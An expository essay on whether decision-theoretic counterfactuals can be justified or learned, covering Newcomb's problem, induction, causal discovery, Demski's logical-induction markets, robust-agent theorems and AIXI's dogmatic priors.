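According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the main questions about counterfactuals is how experience of the actual world can justify claims about remote possibilities. The question is easier for predictions, because most of them eventually turn out right or wrong. A counter-inductivist who expects the sun not to rise will see it rise. They may refuse to change their rule, but they can't deny that the prediction failed, and Yudkowsky's imaginary minds don't deny it.

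Salmon makes a more exact point about the long run. If the frequency of an event settles towards a limit, people who use the observed frequency as their estimate will eventually get as close to the limit as they like. People who estimate by counter-induction, subtracting the observed frequency from 1, will stay wrong unless the limit is one half. If a bent coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, for example, the inductive estimate approaches 0.8 and the counter-inductive estimate approaches 0.2. This doesn't prove that the coin will go on behaving as it has, but a supporter of either rule can work out this difference between them.

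Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Leong's post, suggested that agents could get a standard for counterfactuals in a similar way, by acting and checking how good their predictions were. This gives them feedback only about the options they take. Consider an agent that faces Newcomb's problem 100 times and always takes both boxes. The big box is always empty, and the agent earns $100 in total. If it had taken one box, it would have found $10 each time according to the logical counterfactuals, and nothing according to the physical ones. Both sets give the same predictions for everything the agent sees, so checking those predictions can't show which set is better.

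Trying the other option wouldn't decide between them either. If the agent takes one box in round 101, it will find $10. But someone who uses physical counterfactuals expects this too, because a perfect predictor would have foreseen the change. The two sides disagree about what one box would have paid in the 100 rounds where the agent took two, and a later round can't test that.

Still, induction also supports some beliefs that nobody will check. If I throw away a loaf, past experience of bread is a reason to think that it was nourishing, and just as good a reason to think that it would have nourished me if I had eaten it. Much of what people believe about options they did not take has this kind of indirect support, so they seldom worry about the lack of direct feedback.

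Observed cases support a claim about an untaken action only if the untaken case is like them in the ways that matter. For bread, everyone agrees on what those ways are. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist compares the two-boxer with someone who takes one box when the big box is empty, while evidential and functional decision theorists compare the two-boxer with people who take one box and find $10. An agent cannot learn which comparison to make from any amount of experience with the boxes. So the analogy with induction defends ordinary counterfactuals quite well, but it fails in the cases that led decision theorists to ask for a theory.

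### Defences of induction that avoid the circle

Some philosophers have tried to defend induction without using it. Salmon borrows Herbert Feigl's distinction between validating a rule, which means deriving it from other rules one accepts, and vindicating it, which means showing that it suits a purpose. Validation must either stop at a rule that has not been validated or go in a circle, but vindication may not need to use the rule it defends.

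Hans Reichenbach offered the best-known vindication of induction. He accepted that nobody can show that events have stable frequencies. But if they do, people who keep projecting the frequencies they observe will eventually find them, and if they don't, no method will. He compared this to a doctor who can't promise that an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could. A clairvoyant might predict events that seem to follow no pattern, but people could then come to trust the predictions because of the clairvoyant's record of success, which is also induction.

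Henderson describes several weaknesses in this defence. Many other rules lead to the same results in the long run, so Reichenbach's argument barely limits what people may predict tomorrow. Reichenbach also assumes that there is no harm in trying. He compares the inductivist to someone casting a net in unexplored waters, who has nothing to lose if there are no fish, but in real cases people can lose a lot by trying.

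Even so, the argument has a form worth copying, which is that if any method works, this one does. Salmon says that to refute it, a critic would have to describe a possible world where induction fails and some other method succeeds. For methods of choosing, such worlds are easy to describe. For any way of forming counterfactuals, we can imagine a predictor who puts $10 in the box only for agents that don't use it. Agents that use that method then do worse than agents that don't.

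It is hard to exclude this predictor as unfair without settling the question that the exclusion was meant to help with. The rule would be to consider only problems where the payoff depends on *what* an agent chooses and not on *how* it chooses. Causal decision theorists deny that the contents of Newcomb's boxes depend on what the agent chooses, while functional decision theorists say that they do, in the sense that matters.

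An agent might instead copy whoever does best, as Reichenbach's inductivist copies the clairvoyant. In Newcomb's problem, it would take one box. In the smoking lesion problem, it would give up smoking because non-smokers get less cancer, even though smoking is harmless there. Copying the successful is therefore close to evidential decision theory, so causal and functional decision theorists have no reason to accept it as a neutral test.

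Gerhard Schurz has developed Reichenbach's thought about the clairvoyant into a theorem. His "meta-inductivist" tracks the success of a finite number of prediction methods. It predicts an average of their predictions, weighting each method by how far its success rate exceeds the meta-inductivist's own. Whatever the data, its success rate approaches that of the best method. Schurz infers that using this strategy is reasonable before one knows anything about the world. He thinks experience then gives us a reason to use induction, since inductive methods have done best so far. Some critics doubt that this fully solves Hume's problem, because the theorem covers only finitely many methods.

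The strategy depends on being able to score forecasters without following them. If one forecaster predicts rain and another predicts sunshine, the weather shows who was right, whichever of them the meta-inductivist believed. In the 100 rounds of Newcomb's problem, though, one adviser always recommends taking one box and another always recommends taking two. The agent follows the second adviser and earns $100. The first adviser's score is $1,000 according to the logical counterfactuals but zero according to the physical ones, because every big box was empty. The agent needs to know which counterfactuals are right before it can score the first adviser, so it can't use the scores to find out.

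The nearest thing to a counterpart is the theory of bounded inductive rationality that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer proposed in 2023, in which the agent never needs a score for an option it didn't take. But the theory avoids Leong's circle only by doing without the counterfactuals he wanted to justify.

### Is this only the problem of justifying anything?

One answer to Leong was that he had rediscovered a general difficulty. As Worley describes it, to know whether something is true, you need a criterion for deciding, but then you need to know whether the criterion is right, and so on. He considers the problems of induction and causality, among many others, to be versions of this problem. He remarked under Leong's post that people manage to reason in spite of it. On this view, counterfactuals have no special problem, and anyone who rejects them for being circular should reject everything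 else too.

TAG replied that people get round these circles by making predictions and seeing what works, but that they can do this only in some areas, and philosophers worry about the others. Worley suspected that the remaining questions are metaphysical and make no difference to what anyone does. That may be true of many philosophical questions, but in Newcomb's problem the two answers lead to different actions and different amounts of money.

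Demski is largely dismissive of the general problem. He points out that it comes from demanding a justification for every belief while forbidding both circles and infinite chains. No system of beliefs can meet all these demands, so a system's failure to meet them doesn't count against it. An agent can know something without being able to justify it. But Demski objects to treating so many problems as one, because people who think they have solved one will assume they have solved the others, and people who prove one insoluble may give up on the rest.

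Circular justification seems a poor reason to reject counterfactuals, since every basic way of reasoning is justified circularly. But this defense seems to work equally well for the agent with two possible worlds and the agent with four, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

Leong ends his 2021 post by saying that he felt certain he understood counterfactuals much better, but was struggling to turn this understanding into a concrete theory or even explain how his view helped. He blamed this on not knowing how to handle circular reasoning in general, since there are far too many ways to make one's beliefs consistent. He later noticed that people can compare those ways only from within some framework, so the comparison is circular too.

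### From one decision theory to another

Leong's later post *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* discusses an example from the researcher Stephen Casper, who imagined an agent outside the universe using causal decision theory to decide what program an agent inside should run. Casper concluded that the inner agent should use functional decision theory. This looks self-defeating, because if causal decision theory is mistaken, it seems odd to trust its recommendation. Leong answers that everyone has to start reasoning from somewhere, and that rejecting one's starting point can be a legitimate result. He calls this process "reflective equilibrium", the usual name for the kind of mutual adjustment Goodman described.

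The figures for Newcomb's problem support Casper, provided that the outer agent chooses before the predictor does, so that the program the agent installs causes the prediction. Even by physical counterfactuals, a one-boxing program is then worth $10 and a two-boxing program $1, so a causal decision theorist installs a one-boxer. Leong's 2021 claim was therefore too strong. An agent doesn't always approve of its own way of choosing, and checking whether it does can give it a reason to change.

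The result depends on when the agent does the checking. If it chooses a program after the predictor has filled the boxes, the usual causal argument for two-boxing applies, so a causal decision theorist chooses a two-boxing program and sees nothing to correct. Causal reasoning is equally available at both times, so someone who favors the earlier standpoint needs a reason from outside causal decision theory. Leong says only that the shift is a plausible way to handle the circle, and that he doesn't know whether it is the best.

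## Can counterfactuals be learned without already having some?

Leong's circle would matter less if an agent could start with no counterfactuals and learn them from experience. Some of his readers think an agent can, using a method statisticians have had for decades. Zack Davis argued this in the discussion under *$1000 USD prize*, Leong's post announcing his competition, and called it "a solved problem".

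### From a record of observations to a graph

Davis's agent sorts what it senses into variables, such as whether it is raining, whether the sprinkler is on, and whether the sidewalk is wet, and records their values each day. It then summarises the statistical relationships between them in a *Bayesian network*, a graph whose arrows encode which variables are independent of which others. In this case, two arrows point to the sidewalk, one from the rain and one from the sprinkler.

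A record of what happened can sometimes show which way causation runs. Suppose it rains on half the days, the sprinkler runs on half the days regardless of the weather, and the sidewalk is wet if either happens. Over all days, the sprinkler and the rain are unrelated. But on days when the sidewalk is wet, the chance of rain is two thirds, and this rises to 1 if the sprinkler is off and falls to one half if it is on. Two separate causes of a common effect typically leave this pattern. If the sidewalk caused both the rain and the sprinkler, they would be related over all days and become unrelated once we knew whether the sidewalk was wet.

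Once the agent has the graph, it can use Pearl's method of setting one variable and recomputing only what depends on it. If the agent's decision is one of the variables, the agent can work out what would follow from each option. Davis says this is all counterfactuals are, and that the account isn't circular because it builds them from simpler parts that a programmer could write.

A commenter makes a similar case in *Is the explanation in the post somehow not an explanation of counterfactuals?*, using short programs with random inputs instead of graphs. In the sidewalk example, the program randomly sets whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, and makes the sidewalk wet if either is true. Suppose the agent sees a wet sidewalk and a running sprinkler, and asks whether the sidewalk would have been dry with the sprinkler off. It works out that the chance of rain is one half, then switches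 the sprinkler off in the program, reruns it, and finds that the sidewalk would have been dry with probability one half. A machine can follow these steps without already understanding what "would have" means.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can say how counterfactuals work without using them, but it takes the program or the graph as given. Davis admitted that the statistics don't determine a unique graph. Another reader of the post thought the difficulty went deeper, because real variables are rarely quite independent and there is seldom enough data to check. Davis asked whether the reader was objecting to the graphs themselves or only to the practical difficulty of finding the right one. The reader answered that finding it was "the core part" and included choosing the variables. Human experts usually draw the graph, and statisticians then estimate the size of the effects.

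One of Leong's own worries was that the idea of a variable may already contain a counterfactual, since calling a light switch a variable suggests that it could have been off when it was on. He left this question open. The problem seems minor for Davis, because his agent needs only a table of past readings, and the switch really was on at some times and off at others.

The other worry, about Newcomb's problem, is harder to answer. When the agent alters its own decision in the model, we have to decide whether the prediction changes too. Causal decision theorists keep it fixed and functional decision theorists don't, and the instruction to leave everything else alone doesn't settle which of them is right. The commenter who favours programs saw no puzzle here, because the agent first decides what kind of chooser to be, then the predictor fills the boxes, and then the agent acts, so all the reasoning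 runs forwards in time. This leads to one-boxing, but it places the decision before the prediction, which a two-boxer already standing in front of the boxes won't accept.

### Evolution in place of a designer

The winner of Leong's prize, tailcalled, also thinks that part of the circle can be removed, but starts from physics. The basic laws work almost equally well forwards and backwards, so they don't show by themselves that earlier states produce later ones. However, the universe began in a highly ordered state, and almost no possible final state leads back to such a beginning. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if ours did, unless the universe started there and developed forwards. tailcalled concludes that causation is real, while counterfactuals are altered models people make up to ask questions about it. Price starts from the same facts about entropy but concludes that the direction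 of causation reflects our position in time, so the physics alone isn't enough to establish either conclusion.

tailcalled then sketches a proof that causal reasoning pays. A programmer is about to start up an AI and can choose its code, so the programmer treats the future as a function of the code.

1. Suppose the AI affects the world only through its outputs, and the world responds to them as a causal process would.
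2. Take two programs that give the same outputs, except that the first follows causal decision theory in some situations where the second does not.
3. In those situations, the first program picks the action that leads to the highest expected utility.
4. The programmer should therefore expect the first program to do better.

So a programmer who accepts a single kind of counterfactual, about what would happen if the code were different, has a reason to build an agent that uses counterfactuals for all its decisions.

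The sketch makes three assumptions that tailcalled thinks are unrealistic. The AI must have unlimited computing power, because following causal decision theory exactly would take an enormous amount. The programmer must care only about the consequences of running the code. And there must be a sharp boundary around the AI, so that its code affects the world only through its outputs. If the code were in a public repository, others could read it and predict the AI, and tailcalled accepts that causal decision theory fails in such problems.

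The boundary assumption therefore excludes Newcomb's problem from the proof. In most of the remaining cases, evidential and functional agents would act the same way as causal ones. tailcalled notes that the proof can't distinguish causal decision theory from a different theory that always gives the same results. tailcalled also suggests that a leaky boundary would probably call for some variant of causal decision theory, but doesn't say which.

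The programmer also begins with a counterfactual, so tailcalled replaces the programmer with evolution to remove it. No one has to imagine what would happen with different genes, because evolution produces many organisms with slightly different genes, and some of them leave more descendants. If creatures that reason causally have more descendants, they become more common. This is a fact about what happened, whether causal reasoning helped them reproduce or was a side effect of something else that did. However, tailcalled finds the causal description more enlightening, and concedes that Leong's circularity perhaps "sneaks back a bit" at that point.

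Selection favours creatures that leave more descendants, for whatever reason. Suppose the dollars in Newcomb's problem were offspring, and one creature in a hundred inherited a tendency to take one box. One-boxers would have ten offspring each and two-boxers would have one, so after three generations 91 per cent of the population would be one-boxers, whom a causal decision theorist considers irrational. Now suppose that an inherited lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Selection would make smokers rarer, even though smoking was a harmless pleasure.

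tailcalled's argument does show that habits of counterfactual thinking can come from a process that has none. A species, at least, can learn them from scratch, though each creature is simply born with the results.

### What observation leaves open

An agent that wants to learn causes within its own lifetime faces a more general obstacle. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* describes a 1,000-ohm resistor with 1 volt across it and 1 milliamp running through it. These readings are the same whether the power supply holds the voltage or the current steady. Replacing the resistor with a 2,000-ohm one would cut the current to half a milliamp if the supply holds the voltage steady, but raise the voltage to 2 volts if it holds the current steady. Nobody could predict from the original readings alone which would happen.

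An engineer can find out what would happen with a different resistor by swapping it in. One reader objected that unless someone actually makes the swap, this only grounds counterfactuals in more counterfactuals, because saying what an engineer "can" find out is already a counterfactual claim. The post's author thought the objection was basically right and concluded that counterfactuals belong to people's models of the world, though a model still has to match the world to be useful.

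*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) makes the obstacle precise with a theorem about three levels of causal question, which Pearl named seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions about what tends to go with what, doing covers what happens if someone intervenes, and imagining covers what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that, for almost every causal model, knowing all the answers at one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model picked at random in a suitable way has zero probability of being an exception.

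A medical trial can show the gap between doing and imagining, just as the resistor shows the gap between seeing and doing. Suppose doctors give a drug to a random half of their patients, and half of each group recovers. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure every patient who would otherwise have stayed ill and keep ill every patient who would otherwise have recovered. Both accounts fit the results, however many patients take part. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it on the first account and stayed ill without it on the second.

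A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, so nobody ever sees both outcomes for the same patient. In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland called this "the fundamental problem of causal inference". Statisticians get round it by comparing groups, assigning patients at random so that the groups are alike in other respects. This gives them the drug's average effect, but not what would have happened to a particular patient.

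Random assignment doesn't help in Newcomb's problem. If the agent tosses a coin to decide how many boxes to take, a perfect predictor foresees the result. The big box's contents still differ between one-box and two-box rounds, and a good experiment is supposed to remove such differences.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright sums up the general lesson as "no causes in, no causes out". The review article *Causal Inference* (2025) likewise says that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. Davis's sprinkler example needs them too. To infer the arrows from the data, the agent must assume that no hidden factor affects several of the variables at once, and that variables that look unrelated are not related in two ways that cancel out. Davis accepted the general point in a later comment, saying that Pearl repeatedly insists on it.

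The critics are therefore right that learning about causes requires some causal assumptions. But these assumptions can be far more general than what the agent learns from them. For example, someone may assume there are no hidden common causes without knowing whether sprinklers wet sidewalks.

### Woodward's circle

James Woodward's account of causation shows how an agent might use some causal knowledge to gain more. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he holds roughly that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. This definition looks circular because an intervention is itself a kind of cause. Critics have long raised this objection to theories of this type, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* has a section on it.

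Woodward admits that he defines causation in causal terms, but he considers the circularity harmless. An intervention on X with respect to Y must control X, must not affect Y except through X, and must be unrelated to any other causes of Y. None of these conditions refers to whether X causes Y. For example, someone who wants to know whether a falling barometer causes storms can push the needle down by hand and watch the sky. To count this as an intervention, they need to know that moving their hand doesn't affect the weather in some other way, but they don't need to know already whether barometers affect it.

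This defence is convincing for someone who has some causal knowledge and wants more. It doesn't explain how anyone could begin with none, and Woodward doesn't claim that it does. Newcomb's problem also poses a difficulty for it, because the contents of the big box affect how much the agent gets and are perfectly correlated with the agent's choice, however the agent makes it. None of the agent's choices therefore meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention, so the agent never runs the experiment that his definition refers to, no matter how many times it plays.

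An outsider might still carry out the intervention. Suppose that the predictor foresees only the agent's own choices, and that a passer-by hands the agent the small box after the agent has taken the big one. The agent then has $11. Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists would all predict this result, so even a genuine intervention wouldn't settle their disagreement about what the agent should choose.

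### Learning from repeated Newcomb problems

Demski's own example of learning counterfactuals runs into the same difficulty. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he imagines an agent that uses the permissive theory and faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly. It learns by logical induction, so traders bet on what each option would pay, and the market prices are the agent's expectations. Let p be the probability the agent gives to taking one box, which is also its probability that the big box is full. As before, on the physical hypothesis, taking one box is worth 10p and taking two is worth 1 + 10p. On the logical hypothesis, they are worth 10 and 1.

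If the agent is nearly certain what it will do, the hypotheses make nearly the same prediction about that option. When p is close to 0, for example, both imply that two boxes will pay about $1, so the agent learns little from taking them. It can learn more when it is unsure what it will do, perhaps because the value of experimenting with one box roughly equals the extra dollar from taking both. The table shows what each hypothesis implies when p is one half, and how the physical figures change once the agent has acted.

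| | One box would pay | Two boxes would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Logical hypothesis | $10 | $1 |
| Physical hypothesis, before the choice | $5 | $6 |
| Physical hypothesis, after taking one box | $10 | $11 |
| Physical hypothesis, after taking two boxes | $0 | $1 |

Whichever option the agent takes, the logical hypothesis gives exactly the right payoff and the physical hypothesis is wrong by $5. Demski thinks traders who believe the physical hypothesis still don't go broke, because the market also has a price for the option that the agent didn't take.

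Suppose the physical hypothesis sets the prices, and a trader who believes the logical one buys a claim to the one-box payoff for $5 and sells a claim to the two-box payoff for $6. If the agent takes one box and finds $10, the trader gains $5 on the first claim. But the big box was full, so according to the physical hypothesis two boxes would have paid $11. The price of the second claim rises from $6 to $11, and the trader loses $5 on it. If the agent takes two boxes instead, the trader gains $5 on the second claim and loses $5 on the first. The trader breaks even in both cases, whatever the value of p, because the two physical prices always differ by $1.

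No later observation can correct the price of $11, because nobody will ever see what taking two boxes would have paid in that round. Demski therefore suspected that the physical hypothesis could dominate the market forever. He considered this a serious fault, since an agent should be able to learn such things by experimenting.

Eisenstat once defended the agent's beliefs as reasonable. An agent that believes the physical hypothesis takes one box only as an experiment, so it might think that the predictor rewards experiments with $10 but not one-boxing done for its own sake. Nothing it sees could disprove this. Demski replied that learning is impossible if the predictor works like that, but that this doesn't justify a method of learning that lets the physical hypothesis win in the ordinary problem. He wondered, though, whether a method that avoided this fault would fail with Eisenstat's predictor.

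It is also unclear whether the physical hypothesis would survive. The critic who proposed the revised troll pointed out that after the agent takes one box, one trader thinks two boxes would have paid $11 and another thinks $1. Any price in between could count as the market price. If that price stayed where it was before the agent acted, the logical trader would lose nothing on the untaken option and would keep the profit on the other. Demski answered that the price moves because the traders with the most money change their minds when they see what the agent did. But he admitted that he had only tried and failed to show that the physical hypothesis would not survive, and hadn't tried to prove that it would.

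The critic then described traders whose demand changes so abruptly that a wide range of prices would balance the market, but conceded that adding other kinds of trader would spoil the example. They never settled the question. The critic still worried that the result could depend on how traders trade as well as on what they believe. This seems a good reason to doubt that such a market could discover the right counterfactual. Both hypotheses fit everything the agent sees, so if one drives out the other, it is because of the rules for pricing options that nobody took.

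### Bets with refunds

Demski would change those rules by using the conditional bets he proposed for his restricted theory. The bookmaker refunds such a bet if the agent doesn't take the option it covers. In the example above, the logical trader would again pay $5 for the one-box payoff and sell the two-box payoff for $6. If the agent takes one box, the trader gains $5 on the first bet and gets a refund on the second. If the agent takes two, the trader gets a refund on the first bet and gains $5 on the second. The physical traders now lose money in every round where the agent is unsure of its choice, and eventually lose their influence.

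The agent then learns to take one box, but it hasn't seen anything that it wouldn't have seen under the old rules. With refunds, the market no longer scores bets on options that the agent doesn't take. The market learns how much the agent gets when it takes each option, which is a conditional expectation. A causal decision theorist can object that the refunds discard the disputed question of what the other option would have paid.

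Refunds also don't help an agent that is certain it will take two boxes. The market refunds every bet on taking one box, and both hypotheses correctly predict a payoff of $1, so the physical traders lose nothing. The agent can learn from these bets only if it is at least occasionally unsure of its choice.

Demski still had to stop the Troll Bridge proof from setting the price of these bets. A conditional bet is normally made up of two ordinary bets, and in the discussion of his post he suggested binding them together so that nobody could trade them separately. A trader who believed the proof could then bet that the bridge would blow up if the agent crossed, but would profit only if both happened, and would lose if the agent crossed and the bridge held. Demski admitted that this "sounds like a huge hack". The change would at least let experience of crossing count for more than the proof, provided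 the agent does cross.

### Learning to choose without counterfactuals

If refunded bets lead the agent to conditional expectations anyway, it might as well learn those directly. A reader of the resistor post recommended giving up counterfactuals altogether. The reader suggested that people ask what a system *will* do in a similar setup if they act in a certain way, rather than what it would do, so that there are "no counterfactuals, only possible factuals".

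Not all learning about what to do requires counterfactuals. In the repeated Newcomb problem, an agent can record that it got $10 whenever it took one box and $1 whenever it took two, and take one box from then on. It needs no beliefs about what the other option would have paid. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory of bounded inductive rationality is a more careful version of the same idea.

An agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from the notebook, however. Suppose an agent has had 100 bad headaches and 100 mild ones, and took a pill for 80 of the bad ones and 20 of the mild ones. Bad headaches went away within an hour 40 per cent of the time with the pill and 20 per cent without it, while mild ones did so 90 per cent of the time with the pill and 80 per cent without it. The pill helped with both kinds, but because the agent mostly took it for bad headaches, the overall success rate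 was 50 per cent with the pill and 68 per cent without it. An agent that kept only the totals would stop taking a useful pill.

Someone who favours conditional expectations can fairly answer that an agent should use everything it knows when it chooses. It can feel how bad the headache is, so it should look only at similar headaches, and among those, taking the pill has the better expected outcome. This works as long as the agent can observe whatever influenced its past choices. If some unnoticed symptom had led it to take the pill, it would draw the wrong conclusion from its records, and it could discover this only by experimenting or by making an assumption about what causes what.

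The smoking lesion is a case of this sort. Evidential decision theorists often reply that a smoker would feel the urge that the lesion produces. Once smokers know they have the urge, deciding to smoke gives them no further evidence about the lesion, so they may as well smoke. This matches the advice of causal decision theory without using counterfactuals, but it depends on people being able to notice the urge.

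The notebook also has no records of options the agent has never tried. The agent can apply its records to a new option only by treating it as similar to something it has tried, and its prior determines what counts as similar. The notebook doesn't protect an agent that respects logic from the Troll Bridge proof either, since the proof works by lowering the conditional expectation of crossing. Demski wanted counterfactuals in the first place because of this problem.

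Learning conditional expectations is therefore an alternative to learning counterfactuals, and it is enough for many repeated decisions. But two-boxers reject this alternative, so it can't show them that their counterfactuals are mistaken.

### What capable agents must have learned

Some recent theorems start with an agent that already chooses well and show that it must have learned something about causes. The best known is in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which considers an agent that has to keep making good decisions when its environment changes in many different ways. Each change is an intervention on some part of the environment or a mixture of such interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent always chooses optimally, one can work out the causal graph of everything relevant to its goals, along with its probabilities, just from how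 the agent's decisions vary. If the agent is only nearly optimal, one can recover an approximate version.

The proof works by describing to the agent a mixture of two changes to the environment and gradually adjusting the proportions until the agent switches to a different decision. The switching point depends on how the two changes affect the agent's payoffs, so enough of these points reveal the causal structure.

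Together with the causal hierarchy theorem, this gives a stronger version of Cartwright's motto. Passive observation doesn't generally determine a causal model, and an agent can't cope with all these changes without one. An agent that has only watched the world must therefore either start with causal assumptions or do badly under some of these changes.

The theorem's assumptions limit what it shows about decision counterfactuals. The environment must have a true causal graph, and the best decision must depend on the state of the environment. The agent's decision must not alter the parts of the environment that matter to its payoff, just as taking an umbrella doesn't alter the weather. It must also be possible to change how the agent chooses without changing how the rest of the environment behaves. A predictor that fills boxes according to how the agent chooses violates this last condition.

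In *General Agents Contain World Models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) drop the restriction on what decisions can affect. They prove that if an agent can pursue a wide range of goals that take many steps, its behaviour reveals how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Suppose the agent will push a door 100 times and can bet either that it will open at most k times or that it will open more than k times. If the agent switches from one bet to the other when k is around 70, it is treating each push as having about a 70 per cent chance of opening the door. The more steps the agent can plan for, the more accurate the model recovered from its behaviour must be. An agent that cares only about the next step need not have such a model.

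This result also requires that the agent can see the full state of its environment, that the probabilities stay fixed, and that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. The model that the agent must have describes what follows each action in each state. In the repeated Newcomb problem, its entries would be that $10 follows taking one box and $1 follows taking two. A two-boxer can accept these entries and still believe that, in each round where the agent took one box, it would have got $11 by taking both.

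## What guarantee of good decisions is left?

Richens and his colleagues start with agents that already choose well and show what those agents must have learned. Anyone who thinks counterfactuals are subjective needs a theorem in the other direction, showing that an agent that learns by certain rules comes to choose well, even if its first beliefs were poor. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski says such a theorem would explain why anyone should expect counterfactual reasoning to be useful. He hasn't proved one, but he lists the conditions he expects it to need.

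### What a learning theorem would have to assume

The most important condition is that there are no traps. Demski describes two theorems. The weaker one assumes that the environment has no traps and that the agent is nearly certain of this from the start. The stronger one would assume nothing about the agent's initial beliefs. It would show that if an agent cares enough about the future, only a fear of traps can stop it from exploring as much as it needs to.

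An agent that is forced to explore needs the world to be safe, whatever the agent believes. Suppose it picks at random in one round in 100, and one of its two options is a button that destroys the world. Each round, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of pressing the button at random, so the world has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 rounds.

Demski's agents explore only when they expect the information to be worth more than what they give up to get it. Suppose a familiar option gives a reward of 5 each round, and the agent thinks an untried one has a 10 per cent chance of giving 10 every round and otherwise gives nothing. With one round left, the untried option is worth only 1, so the agent ignores it. With 100 rounds left, the agent tries it, because trying it once and then keeping whichever option is better is worth 545.5 on average, while never trying it is worth 500. But if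 the agent also thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that trying the option causes a disaster with a loss of 100,000, trying it is worth only about 445, and the agent leaves it alone. That is sensible if the danger is real, but the agent will never find out if it isn't.

The agent also needs adequate feedback about how well it is doing. The simplest assumption is that it receives a reward after every round. Demski also considers a human supervisor who could comment on options the agent did not take, and perhaps warn it about traps. This feedback would supply some of the evidence the agent can't get from experience, but he notes that people could comment on only a few such options and are not good at rating them with numbers.

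Demski expects a guarantee for the permissive theory to need a third condition, that the agent faces no problems like Newcomb's, where causal and evidential decision theory disagree. Without this condition, he thinks one could still show that the agent rules out every hypothesis that experiments can rule out, and chooses among the rest by how plausible it finds them. The physical and logical hypotheses about the boxes would both survive, and anyone who accepts the permissive theory would have to say that nothing better is possible.

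Demski is less sure about the last condition, that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Ordinary Bayesian learning can go wrong without it. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time or 60 per cent. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After ten more heads than tails, the agent favours 60 per cent by about 58 to 1. A later run of tails will reverse this, and the agent will swing between two false beliefs forever. If the two beliefs call for incompatible strategies, its choices may swing too. Demski hopes that logical induction can avoid this, because a trader can profit from one regularity without modelling everything else.

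### Optimal by its own prior

The critic who disputed whether a "right" prior exists also doubted that any theorem of this sort could help. Any subjective method is provably optimal relative to its own prior. If the method failed some other test, a subjectivist would reject the test and keep doing what seemed best. The critic concluded that passing such a test can't make anyone more confident in the method.

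Demski replied that this describes optimality results done badly. Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. He thinks its guarantee is fairly good, because it does not predict much worse than any computable method. Marcus Hutter designed AIXI by combining Solomonoff's prior with a rule for choosing actions. AIXI is guaranteed to take the action that is best by its own estimate, but Demski calls this "hardly any guarantee at all in terms of reward gained".

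*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a prior that favors short programs guarantees little about decisions. Which programs are short depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the number of errors Solomonoff induction makes by at most a constant. AIXI has no such limit, because some languages produce what Leike and Hutter call a "dogmatic prior".

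To build one, we can start with any policy that a computer could follow, however bad. We then describe a world that looks exactly as AIXI would otherwise expect while AIXI follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once AIXI departs from it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and AIXI gives this world a probability of 10/11 and its ordinary expectations 1/11. Leaving the policy is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the ordinary expectations predict the highest possible reward. AIXI will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects an average reward above 0.1 from doing so. Its observations along the way can't change these probabilities, because the two sets of expectations differ only about what happens if it leaves.

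For example, AIXI might have to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, earning a reward of 1 for each correct guess. With a suitable dogmatic prior, it follows a policy that gets only every third digit right, although random guessing would get half right. It avoids this only if it values nothing beyond the next reward, because then the prospect of a bad future doesn't affect its choices. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a longer treatment of the same subject, also describes a prior under which a version of AIXI with limited computing power never acts at all.

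AIXI's beliefs about the value of its own policy become accurate, but its beliefs about the actions it avoids may stay wrong forever, like those of the pessimist who never crosses Troll Bridge. Leike and Hutter also examine a weaker standard, which a policy meets if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this standard, because some computable environment rewards any given choice forever and punishes the alternatives. They conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory", dependent on the choice of language.

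This supports the critic's view of AIXI, but the same paper describes an exception that supports Demski. In some environments, what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action, and the agent can always return to any state it has left. If an agent in such an environment looks further and further ahead as time passes, its results approach the best possible, even if its prior is dogmatic. This is the kind of theorem Demski wants, although it isn't about counterfactuals and it relies on there being no traps.

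An agent that may face traps can overcome a bad prior by exploring more than it thinks worthwhile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one such method, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which eventually does as well on average as the best policy could from the agent's current situation. An agent can meet this standard by walking into a trap, where doing the best it can may be easy. BayesExp also must take actions it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee no longer depends on the prior, but few people would want to rely on an agent that satisfied it.

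### Guarantees from partial hypotheses

Demski's third example is *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses are too simple to describe the whole world. A hypothesis can state some facts about the world and leave the rest open. The agent judges each policy by the worst result that the hypothesis allows. Suppose the agent believes only that the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn is always between 40 and 70 per cent. A bet that pays $10 if the ball is red is worth at least $4 on average, and a bet that pays $10 if it isn't red is worth at least $3. The agent bets on red, and it will average at least $4 if that belief is true.

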